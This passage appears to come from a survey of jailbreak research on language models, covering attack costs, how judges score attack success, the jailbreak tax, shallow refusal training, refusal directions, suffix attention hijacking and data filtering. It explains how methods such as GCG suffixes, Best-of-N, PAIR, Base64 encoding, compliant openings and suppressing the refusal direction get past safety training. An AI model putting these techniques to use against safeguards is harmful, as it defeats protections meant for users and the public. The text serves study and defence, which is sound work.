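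None of this changes $p$, the part that depends on the model's training. Someone with twenty accounts could make the same 1,000 attempts in a day. Price is also a weak barrier. Running Best-of-N with up to 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost Hughes and colleagues \$9 and succeeded on half of the requests. An attacker can also run most of the search on open models, out of the commercial provider's sight. RAILS used hundreds of thousands of evaluations on open models, then at most 20 queries per request to the commercial model. When an attacker runs a downloaded model, no provider can impose limits.

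Withholding output probabilities has a similar effect. It kept Andriushchenko and colleagues from running their search on Claude, and the transferred suffixes failed completely on two Claude models. The other attack still worked on both.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer's own tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass all 520 prompts 59 percent of the time, and a new version with a rate of 1 in 2,000 would do so 77 percent of the time. A clean result therefore hardly helps to tell the two versions apart. It is far more informative about common failures, since a model that failed 1 percent of the time would pass every prompt only about once in 185 tests.

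## HarmBench and StrongREJECT: deciding whether an attack succeeded

Success rates also depend on the judge. Suppose a customer attacks the bookshop's chatbot and gets the reply "I'm sorry, I don't usually give away endings, but the gardener did it," when the butler actually did it.

Suppose a chatbot that is meant to keep a novel's ending secret says "I'm sorry" and then gives a customer the wrong ending. A keyword rule that matches phrases such as "I'm sorry" would classify the reply as a refusal. A moderation service, which screens text for hatred, violence and similar content, would flag nothing, so the attack would again be recorded as a failure. A general-purpose language model's verdict would depend on the researchers' rubric. If the rubric asks whether the chatbot complied, the answer is yes, but if it asks whether the customer now knows the ending, the model needs knowledge of the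 novel to answer. A classifier trained for the job would imitate the decisions people made about similar replies. A person who has read the novel would notice the mistake, but one who hasn't would probably count the attack as a success.

### Five judges on the same replies

Yu and colleagues compared several judges to choose one for GPTFuzzer. They labelled ChatGPT's 7,700 replies to the 77 human-written templates, each filled with 100 questions. A reply didn't count as a jailbreak if ChatGPT played the role the template asked for but withheld the forbidden content.

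They then trained a small language model, RoBERTa, as a classifier on the replies to 80 of the questions and compared it with four other judges on the 1,540 replies to the remaining 20. All figures except the times are percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy | Jailbreaks caught | Other replies wrongly flagged | Success rate it would report | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 71 | 34 | 9 | 18 | under 1 second |
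| OpenAI's moderation service | 68 | 13 | 3 | 7 | 4 minutes |
| ChatGPT with a rubric | 88 | 88 | 12 | 39 | 9 minutes |
| GPT-4 with a rubric | 92 | 92 | 8 | 38 | 87 minutes |
| Trained classifier | 96 | 94 | 3 | 35 | 37 seconds |

The reported success rates follow from the other columns, which imply that about 35 percent of the replies were jailbreaks. A judge that labeled every reply a failed attack would have been 65 percent accurate, so the keyword rule's 71 percent is a poor result. The moderation service did badly partly because a plan for a crime may contain no offensive words.

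The comparison favoured the classifier because Yu and colleagues wrote the definition of a jailbreak, labelled the data and trained the classifier on replies from the same chatbot to the same 77 templates. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that the classifier did much worse on replies from a wide range of models and attacks, agreeing with people only 75 percent of the time.

### HarmBench

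Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench because nearly every paper on automated attacks tested them differently. They counted at least nine set-ups in earlier work. Some differences were easy to overlook, such as the maximum length of the model's reply. When a keyword rule judged success, changing that length alone moved the success rate by up to 30 percent, probably because a longer reply is more likely to include an apology.

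HarmBench fixes the requests, the length of the replies (512 tokens), the way the model picks each token (always the most likely one) and the judge. Of its 510 requests, 200 are ordinary one-line requests like those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 110 come with an image, and 100 come with supporting text, such as a profile of a voter for the model to mislead. The requests with supporting text are meant to ask for things that a search engine can't supply. To check this, one of the researchers spent ten minutes searching for the answers to 20 requests from each of several collections, and found answers to half of the sampled AdvBench requests but none of the sampled HarmBench requests with supporting text.

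HarmBench lets researchers tune their attacks on 100 of the requests but not on the other 410. It also provides a second classifier for attacks that need a judge during the search. PAIR and TAP had used the same judge to guide the search and to score the result, which rewards prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes.

Under HarmBench's criteria, an attack succeeds if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if it does it badly. A malicious program with a bug counts, and so would an answer that names the wrong murderer. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety training from its ability, since otherwise an incompetent model would look safe. Requests for copyrighted text are an exception, because the reply has to contain the actual text. On those requests, attacks succeeded more often against the largest models, perhaps because smaller ones had not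 memorised the text.

To build the judge, the researchers wrote prompts for GPT-4 and adjusted them until its verdicts matched people's labels on about 600 replies. They then trained a version of Llama 2 to copy GPT-4's verdicts. This classifier agreed with people 93 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for GPT-4 with the prompt used in PAIR and 70 percent for a keyword rule. The 93 percent may be slightly too high, because they had tuned the GPT-4 prompts on the same replies.

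HarmBench also tested the judges on replies designed to confuse them. The keyword rule counted almost three quarters of random harmless paragraphs as successful attacks. GPTFuzzer's classifier handled those well, but it wrongly counted about 65 percent of harmful replies that answered a different request from the one asked as successes. HarmBench's classifier was right at least 93 percent of the time in each test.

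Mazeika and colleagues then ran 18 attacks on 33 models. Each attack did poorly on at least one model, but none of the models withstood them all. Within a family, models with 70 billion parameters were no more robust than those with 7 billion, but robustness varied widely between families. This suggests that training matters more than size, and adds to the doubts about Tan and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are harder to attack.

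HarmBench also introduced R2D2, a model trained to refuse requests with GCG suffixes. The researchers kept updating the suffixes during training. GCG succeeded on 5.9 percent of requests to R2D2, compared with 31.8 percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The improvement was smaller against PAIR and TAP, which don't resemble GCG.

### StrongREJECT

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, began with an attack they couldn't reproduce. An earlier paper had reported a 43 percent success rate on GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried it, GPT-4 didn't refuse, but its replies were mostly incoherent or had no useful content.

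Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, gives partial credit. A language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. The ratings run from 1 to 5 and are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If the chatbot says only that someone close to the victim did it, a judge might give it 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing. These become 0.25 and 0.5, so the score is 0.375. A refusal scores zero however informative the rest of the reply is.

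StrongREJECT has 313 requests, all of which the leading models refused when asked plainly. The researchers chose questions that someone with internet access could write a good answer to within an hour, which makes the replies easier to check. Earlier collections included questions that no model could answer, such as one asking whether the user's symptoms meant cancer without listing them.

Five hired labelers rated 1,361 replies from four models, and the different judges' scores were compared with the median human rating for each reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, the keyword rule's scores were 0.48 too high on average. A GPT-4 rubric that asked how harmful the reply was scored 0.21 too high, and PAIR's judge 0.15 too high. The moderation service was 0.16 too low. StrongREJECT's rubric and HarmBench's classifier were both within about 0.01 of the human average, although individual scores were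 typically off by 0.08 or 0.09.

The keyword rule had undercounted jailbreaks in Yu and colleagues' test, but here it greatly overcounted them, probably because the two tests involved different kinds of replies. The rule can count a harmful answer as a refusal if it includes warnings, and it counts an incoherent answer as a jailbreak if it contains no apology. It can therefore undercount successes for one attack and overcount them for another. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking of the attacks correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), compared with correlations of 0.82 for HarmBench's classifier and 0.85 for StrongREJECT's rubric.

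Souly and colleagues then scored 37 attacks on three models and found that most did poorly. The few that did well included PAIR and a method in which one model persuades another. On GPT-4o, the best single attack averaged 0.74, but choosing the best of the 37 for each request raised the average to 0.95.

HarmBench and StrongREJECT treat incompetent answers differently because they measure different things. HarmBench's rule suits a developer who wants to know whether refusal training withstood the attack. StrongREJECT's score is closer to the danger a reply poses, though a convincing reply can still be incorrect. The chatbot's claim about the gardener could score close to 1 if the novel's text wasn't available to the judging model.

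Two other benchmarks appear often in this research. JailbreakBench, also from 2024, publishes jailbreak prompts along with its requests and scoring method, so other researchers can repeat an attack exactly. ClearHarm, from 2025, concentrates on requests with no plausible innocent purpose, whereas many older collections include some "harmful" requests that a good model might reasonably answer.

### The jailbreak tax

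Souly and colleagues suspected that the attacks made the answers worse. They sent the attack prompts to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so that any drop in its scores would reflect reduced ability rather than unwillingness to answer. They also gave GPT-4o ordinary exam questions modified by the attacks. In both experiments, the attacks that best prevented refusals tended to produce the worst answers.

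In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss without grading harmful answers. They made models refuse maths and biology questions with known answers, using either a system prompt instruction or fine-tuning. For some tests they instead reworded school maths problems to be about bombs or drugs, which triggered the model's own safety training. Because the rewording might have made the problems harder, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model could still solve in that form.

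If $a_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $a_J$ is its accuracy on the questions that it answers under attack, then

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{a_0 - a_J}{a_0}.$$

Refusals don't enter into $a_J$, so an attack that rarely works can still have a low tax.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94 percent of the school maths problems. PAIR had a tax of about 91 percent, so only about 8 percent of the answers it obtained were right. Some of this loss may have occurred because PAIR rewrites the request and can damage the problem itself. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying, had little effect on accuracy. Adding a line to the system prompt telling the model to answer after all also had little effect, which shows that the model hadn't lost its ability to do maths. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes.

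The tax was lower on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused the reworded problems because of its own training. PAIR and TAP got it to answer more than 99 percent of them, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26 percent.

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in larger Llama models as in smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found a strong trend among Anthropic's models for the more capable ones to lose less accuracy. They tested 28 attacks on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 percent when allowed to think for as long as possible.

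Much of the trend came from ciphers. In 19 of the 28 attacks, the question and the answer were in code, and Haiku often failed to decode the question. Attacks without ciphers reduced the performance of the models above Haiku by less than 10 percent, and GCG suffixes barely reduced any model's performance. A collection with fewer ciphers would presumably show a lower average tax and a weaker trend. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result for each attack, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones.

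They advise developers not to count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe. This advice seems right for questions with short answers, but the tax may be larger on longer tasks. A preliminary test on an agentic task found an average loss of 40 percent, even with a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful.

### Judges that are themselves fooled

Most researchers still rely on a model to judge replies, and the choice of model can greatly change the reported success rate. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, gave four judges the same 596 replies from HarmBench's human-labelled set, about 45 percent of which people had rated harmful. HarmBench's classifier flagged 97 percent of the harmful replies, while three small general-purpose models with a short rubric flagged 65, 17 and 6 percent. Based on Gao's figures, the four judges would have reported attack success rates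 of about 53, 36, 8 and 3 percent. Gao didn't tune the rubric, and larger models might do better. HarmBench's classifier also had an advantage because its makers had used these replies to develop it.

Judges respond to style as well as content. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite replies as stories, which barely changed how people judged them. The share of harmful replies missed rose by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's classifier and by 20 and 12 points for two others. Rewriting the replies as bullet points made all the judges slightly more accurate. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models which of two sources was safer and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98 percent. Larger models weren't consistently harder to fool. Combining several judges reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

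*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of replies from four open models under five kinds of attack, reports the most pessimistic results. StrongREJECT's classifier had flagged all 6,642 replies as harmful, but people judged only 1,437 of them, or 22 percent, to be harmful. The researchers then gave four other judges equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and the judges did only slightly better than guessing. For example, when the models received requests without an attack, HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 58 percent of those from a larger Gemma model.

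These figures are compatible with the 93 percent agreement that Mazeika and colleagues reported, which was measured on a broader mixture of replies. The researchers behind the newer figures kept only replies that one judge had already flagged, which removed nearly all the obvious refusals, the easy cases. Their figures therefore measure how judges perform on the replies that decide a success rate. For some requests the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right.

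The judge's false positives inflated Best-of-N's success rate the most, because each repeated attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a failure for a success. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. The results that Hughes and colleagues checked by hand should be less affected.

An automated test can reduce the problem by collecting several flagged replies to each request. If 22 percent of flagged replies are really harmful, one flagged reply is poor evidence of a jailbreak. Five would include at least one harmful reply about 71 percent of the time, assuming the judge's errors are independent. They may not be, since a judge that wrongly flags one reply to a request could easily wrongly flag the next.

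### When two success rates are comparable

Even with a perfect judge, the same set of replies can give very different success rates. Suppose a tester asks the bookshop's chatbot for the endings of five novels, three times each.

| Novel | First reply | Second reply | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | refuses | says the ending is thrilling | refuses |
| B | names the murderer | refuses | refuses |
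| C | names the wrong person | refuses | says the ending is thrilling |
| D | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| E | refuses | refuses | names the murderer |

If an attack succeeds whenever at least one of the three replies isn't a refusal, the success rate is 80 percent, because only novel D got three refusals. If only the first reply counts and it has to name the murderer, the rate is 20 percent. Two other reasonable rules both give 40 percent but count different attacks as successes. Counting a correct answer in any of the three replies gives novels B and E, while counting any clear attempt in the first reply gives B and C.

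Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each estimate is accurate. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. A higher survival rate after two years on a new drug than after three years on an old one doesn't show that the new drug is better. Comparing the best of many replies with a single reply, as in the earlier comparison of 392 replies with one, is the same mistake. Taking the best of several suffixes, as Zou and colleagues did for GCG's transfer results, also changes the quantity being estimated.

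Sampling settings can have a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 requests on Llama 2 and found that about 20 percent of single replies were successes at nearly every setting. When they counted the best of 49 replies, the success rate rose with the temperature. At high temperatures, some requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of success, while others became less likely to work. The average for single replies therefore hardly changed, but a small chance of success on each reply makes at least one success in 49 much more likely.

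The second condition can fail because of the requests. One study had reported that attacks succeeded on more than 80 percent of requests about political activities, despite OpenAI's rules against them. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable, so a high success rate on these requests provides little evidence about safety.

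It can also fail because a judge makes different mistakes on different models. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate with one reply per request, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate is

$$\text{ASR} = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, attacks on two systems have the same true success rate of 50 percent, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. On the first system, the judge catches 76 percent of successes and wrongly flags 16 percent of failures, so the measured rate is 46 percent. On the second, it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent, so the measured rate is 60 percent. The second system looks considerably less safe only because the judge flags its replies more readily.

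If researchers know $t$ and $f$ for each system, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - f}{t - f}.$$

Both Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* use a simpler correction. They multiply the measured rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't restore the successes the judge missed. In the example above, it would give 38 percent for the first system and 45 percent for the second. Both figures would be too low, and the systems would still look different.

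Either correction needs human labels for each model and attack, because a judge's error rates on one model's replies may not hold for another's. A sample of a few hundred replies is often enough to reveal a large difference. Souly and colleagues spent \$2,500 to have five people rate each of their 1,361 replies, a little under \$2 per reply. Most research groups can afford that, but the raters were ordinary readers, who may not know whether a technical answer would work.

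## The first few tokens: why these attacks overcome refusal training

GCG, AutoDAN and random search all try to control how a model's reply begins, and when they succeed, a harmful answer often follows. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow safety alignment. Such a model is very likely to begin its reply to a dangerous request with an apology. If the reply begins some other way, the model behaves much more like one without safety training.

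### How deep refusal goes

Refusals tend to start with the same few phrases. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and a version of Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time.

Qi and colleagues first tested how much safety these openings could provide on their own. They took the base versions of both models, which have no safety training, and started each reply with one of five refusal phrases. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions without a refusal phrase, and to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent with one, depending on the phrase. The Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent. Base models have already learned from ordinary writing that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training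 could therefore make a model look safe just by making a few openings more likely.

To find out whether it had done so, the researchers compared each safety-trained model with its base version, one token at a time. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer $y$ to each instruction $x$. They then gave both models the first $k-1$ tokens of that answer and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed:

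$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every token $v$ the same probability. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer.

Suppose safety training has cut the chance that the bookshop's chatbot opens with "The murderer is" from 50 percent to 0.1 percent, but hasn't changed its prediction for the word after that. A customer who simply asks for the ending will almost never get it. But if the reply does start with those three words, the murderer's name is as likely to come next as it was before the training.

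Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies with the first tokens of harmful answers. The model's rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to 42.1 percent with five tokens, 51.5 percent with ten and 57.0 percent with forty. Since the rate levelled off well below 100 percent, safety training must have had some effect on later tokens too.

Ordinary training does little to shape those later tokens. People who write example answers don't usually begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from replies it generates itself. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful continuation for the reward model to penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because every later prediction depends on them. *When Autoregressive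 Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same pattern in a theorem covering two common kinds of safety training. If these arguments are right, shallow refusal is a normal result of current methods rather than one developer's mistake.

The first tokens also matter when someone trains the model further. Six training updates on harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and its predictions changed most at the start of the reply. When Qi and colleagues penalised changes to predictions during such training, most heavily for the first five tokens, the final rate was 4.6 percent instead of 88.9. This is stronger evidence than the divergence measurements, because the researchers limited changes to the opening tokens and the model still refused most harmful requests.

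### Training a model to recover

If refusal is shallow, training a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer should make it more robust. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the model saw up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before an abrupt refusal, and in the other half the refusal came immediately. The researchers mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's original answers to keep it useful. These are the attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percent:

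| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Reply starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, on the researchers' benchmark | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, on the researchers' benchmark | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The training cost little in usefulness. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, Llama-2's win rate went from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

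The improvement was largest against harmful openings, but that test closely resembled the training examples. GCG still succeeded on nearly one in five requests, which suggests that suffixes do more than produce a compliant opening. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks might get past the new training. An attacker who knew about it could, for instance, target words beyond the first few.

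Later work has extended the effects of training in other ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages, which suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 nearly three times as strongly as standard preference training did. The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) assesses the conversation before committing to a decision, and training changed its predictions mostly around that decision. Overwriting the decision made replies safer in some cases and less safe in others, so the decision still has a lot of influence.

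A model that continues a harmful answer may still have the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless replies become easier to tell apart from a model's internal activity as the reply gets longer. The difference is clearest when the researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. This suggests that the model continues partly because ordinary training strongly links detecting harm to refusing only at the start of a reply.

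### Conflicting aims and gaps in coverage

Shallow refusal explains why a compliant opening is so dangerous, but not why a model would produce one. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons in *Jailbroken* (2023).

The first reason is that a chatbot's objectives compete. Developers train it to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. A customer might tell the bookshop's chatbot to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase. The chatbot will probably comply because the instruction is harmless. In ordinary text, refusals rarely follow a cheerful opening, so the chatbot is then less likely to refuse.

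Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. When asked plainly, the model answered only one. Telling it to open with an enthusiastic phrase worked on seven requests, while telling it to open with "Hello!" worked on two. Telling it to avoid the usual language of refusal worked on eight, while giving it the opposite instructions worked on none. The numbers are small, especially in the first comparison, but both differences are in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

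The second reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some requests that it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard code that turns data into letters and digits, and asked for replies in the same code. This worked on 34 percent of requests to GPT-4 and 38 percent of those to Claude v1.3, but on only 3 percent of those to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model that mostly couldn't read the code.

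Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger won't solve either problem. A larger model still has conflicting objectives, and it can interpret more kinds of input that safety training might not cover. They argue that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a simple filter can't detect a harmful request written in a code it can't decode.

Training against particular attacks didn't solve the problem either. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request framed as role play, and even refused a harmless one in the same format. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the 28 attacks tried on the model succeeded.

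This evidence is indirect because Wei and colleagues couldn't examine the commercial models' training data or internal activity. In 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still called their account a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for these failures were insufficiently understood. But the account fits well with shallow refusal. Conflicting instructions can push a model past its usual opening, while an unfamiliar code may prevent the model from starting to refuse.

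### The refusal direction and the suffix's hold on attention

Researchers can look inside open models for the source of refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity, in each. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers suppressed this direction, and refused harmless ones when they strengthened it. One Gemma model, asked about the health benefits of yoga, then replied that such information could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction hardly changed most scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a model's refusals seem largely separable from its abilities.

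Arditi and colleagues also tested how an adversarial suffix affects this refusal direction, using a small Qwen model and a single suffix that worked on it. They measured the direction's activity just before the model replied to each of 128 harmful requests. The direction was strongly active when they sent the requests alone or with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, its activity fell to about the level for harmless requests.

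The cause seemed to lie in the model's attention, the mechanism through which each token draws on information from earlier ones. Arditi and colleagues picked the eight attention components that contributed most to the refusal direction. These components normally drew mainly on the harmful request, but when the suffix was present, they drew more on the suffix. They tested only one suffix on one model, so they don't offer this as a full explanation.

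*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* tested the idea on many more GCG suffixes, mainly on Gemma 2. Nearly all the jailbreaks failed when the researchers blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the chat template's tokens just before the reply. When they also started the reply with a compliant phrase, blocking this flow still stopped more than 60 percent of the attacks for most suffixes. If a suffix only produced the compliant opening, blocking it would have made no difference once that opening was supplied. The result therefore supports the suspicion, raised by GCG's partial success after recovery training, that suffixes do more than produce the opening.

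GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much to those last tokens as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful request contributed very little. The suffixes that dominated attention most also tended to work on the most requests. The correlation was 0.55, so other things clearly matter too.

The researchers then weakened the strongest 1 percent of the connections between the user's text and these last tokens. On a set of prompts that had succeeded 60 percent of the time, the success rate fell to 9 percent on Gemma 2, 16 percent on Qwen2.5 and 24 percent on Llama 3.1. Scores on two general tests fell by at most about 2 percentage points. This is good evidence that attention matters to these attacks, but much weaker evidence that weakening these connections would work as a defence, because the suffixes came from searches against the unmodified models.

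### Refusal geometry in 2026

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. It examined eleven sets of prompts that a model might decline, including dangerous requests, requests with missing information and requests for things a chatbot can't do, and found a different direction for each set. The similarity between two directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

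Strengthening any of these directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mostly changed how it worded the refusal. Suppressing the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the time on the sets unrelated to safety.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They could control safety refusals along one dimension, and several different directions worked about equally well. Even five dimensions weren't enough to control refusals in general. This supports Arditi and colleagues' finding that safety refusals are easy to control, but their result doesn't mean that a model represents refusal in only one way.

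Role-play attacks seem to work through a pattern separate from refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) identifies a direction for a compliant persona, and its similarity to the refusal direction was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. If the persona simply cancelled the refusal, the similarity would be close to −1. A jailbroken model may also still represent a request as harmful. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that a jailbreak can suppress the representation of refusal while leaving that of harmfulness intact.

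Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, connects the refusal direction to shallow refusal. If nearly every refusal in the training data starts with the same token, nearly every example pushes the model's internal activity the same way, and refusal ends up concentrated in a few directions. Labunets measures the variety of the first tokens with a quantity called stable rank, which in this case is simply

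$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k},$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that start with token $k$. Ten equally common openings give a stable rank of 10, and a single opening gives 1. Both of Llama-2's usual refusals start with "I", so training data that resembled its outputs would have a stable rank of about 1.04.

In experiments on a one-billion-parameter model, more varied refusal openings were associated with less concentrated refusals, which were harder to remove by suppressing one direction in the model's internal activity. Varying the openings would be an easy improvement if this holds for larger models. However, the attack altered that internal activity directly, so the results don't show whether varied openings would also help against suffixes or rewritten prompts.

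### When a long enough prompt must exist

All of this describes particular models and training methods. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) tried to prove a more general result in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Informally, their theorem is that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some sufficiently long prompt will make it likely again.

The proof treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved ($P_-$) and one well behaved ($P_+$):

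$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed anything, and safety training makes it very small. A prompt $s$ changes the weights according to how well each source predicts it. The odds in favour of the bad source become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Suppose the bookshop's chatbot starts with a one-in-a-million weight on a source that spoils novels and the rest on a source that doesn't. If each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely to come from the first source as from the second, six sentences make the odds about even and eight make them 100 to 1 in favor of the first. If extra training made the initial weight a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only three more sentences to reach the same odds.

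The theorem depends on two main assumptions. First, the bad source has to behave badly on average whatever the prompt is. Second, the two sources have to remain distinguishable. On text drawn from the bad source, each new sentence must favour that source by an average of at least $\beta$ in log probability, however long the text already is. The theorem then guarantees a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

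sentences that brings the model's average behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the bad source's worst guaranteed level. These conditions are stronger than a non-zero probability of bad text. Language models give nearly every string some tiny probability, but that alone doesn't mean they contain a distinct, persistently bad source.

Nobody knows how to separate a real model into such sources. As a stand-in, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and fed its sentences to the ordinary chat version. The chat model's behaviour deteriorated after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. But the experiments tested disagreeableness and anti-immigration views, which are very different from detailed help with a crime.

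The theorem also doesn't show how hard the prompt is to find. The proof draws it from the bad source, which an attacker doesn't have, so the result doesn't estimate how many queries or how much computing time a search would take. The theorem covers only the next sentence and doesn't guarantee that a long answer would be harmful throughout, let alone correct. The formula gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest such prompt, but a real service might not accept prompts that long. The theorem is best read as a reason to doubt that making a behaviour rarer will ever rule it out.

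### Suppressing an answer and removing the knowledge

Refusal training leaves a model's ability to give harmful answers in place. Llama-2 went back to giving them after six training updates, far too few to have taught it the subjects involved. Models kept their test scores when researchers suppressed the refusal direction, and the most capable models lose little accuracy under many jailbreaks. A developer who calls such a model safe is therefore claiming that no input an attacker could find will produce a harmful answer. Ordinary testing can't establish this worst-case claim, so researchers judge defences that only prevent unsafe text by how well they withstand a search for such inputs.

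A developer can try to avoid this problem by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for several 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They also resisted relearning the material during up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on relevant text. Refusals can disappear quickly because the model already knows the answer, which a filtered model would first have to learn.

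The same researchers found that filtered models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. An attacker who has the right documents can get around the filtering, although finding them may be the hard part. Filtering also works better against harms that require specialised technical knowledge, because a developer can remove the texts that contain it. Writing a threat or a convincing scam takes no rare knowledge, and any model that writes well will have most of the necessary skill.

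A filtered model might agree to a dangerous request and then give a confident but useless answer, which HarmBench and StrongREJECT could both count as a successful attack. To find out whether filtering worked, testers therefore have to check whether the model's answers are correct, including when it has documents to consult.

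## Twelve published defences tested against adaptive attacks

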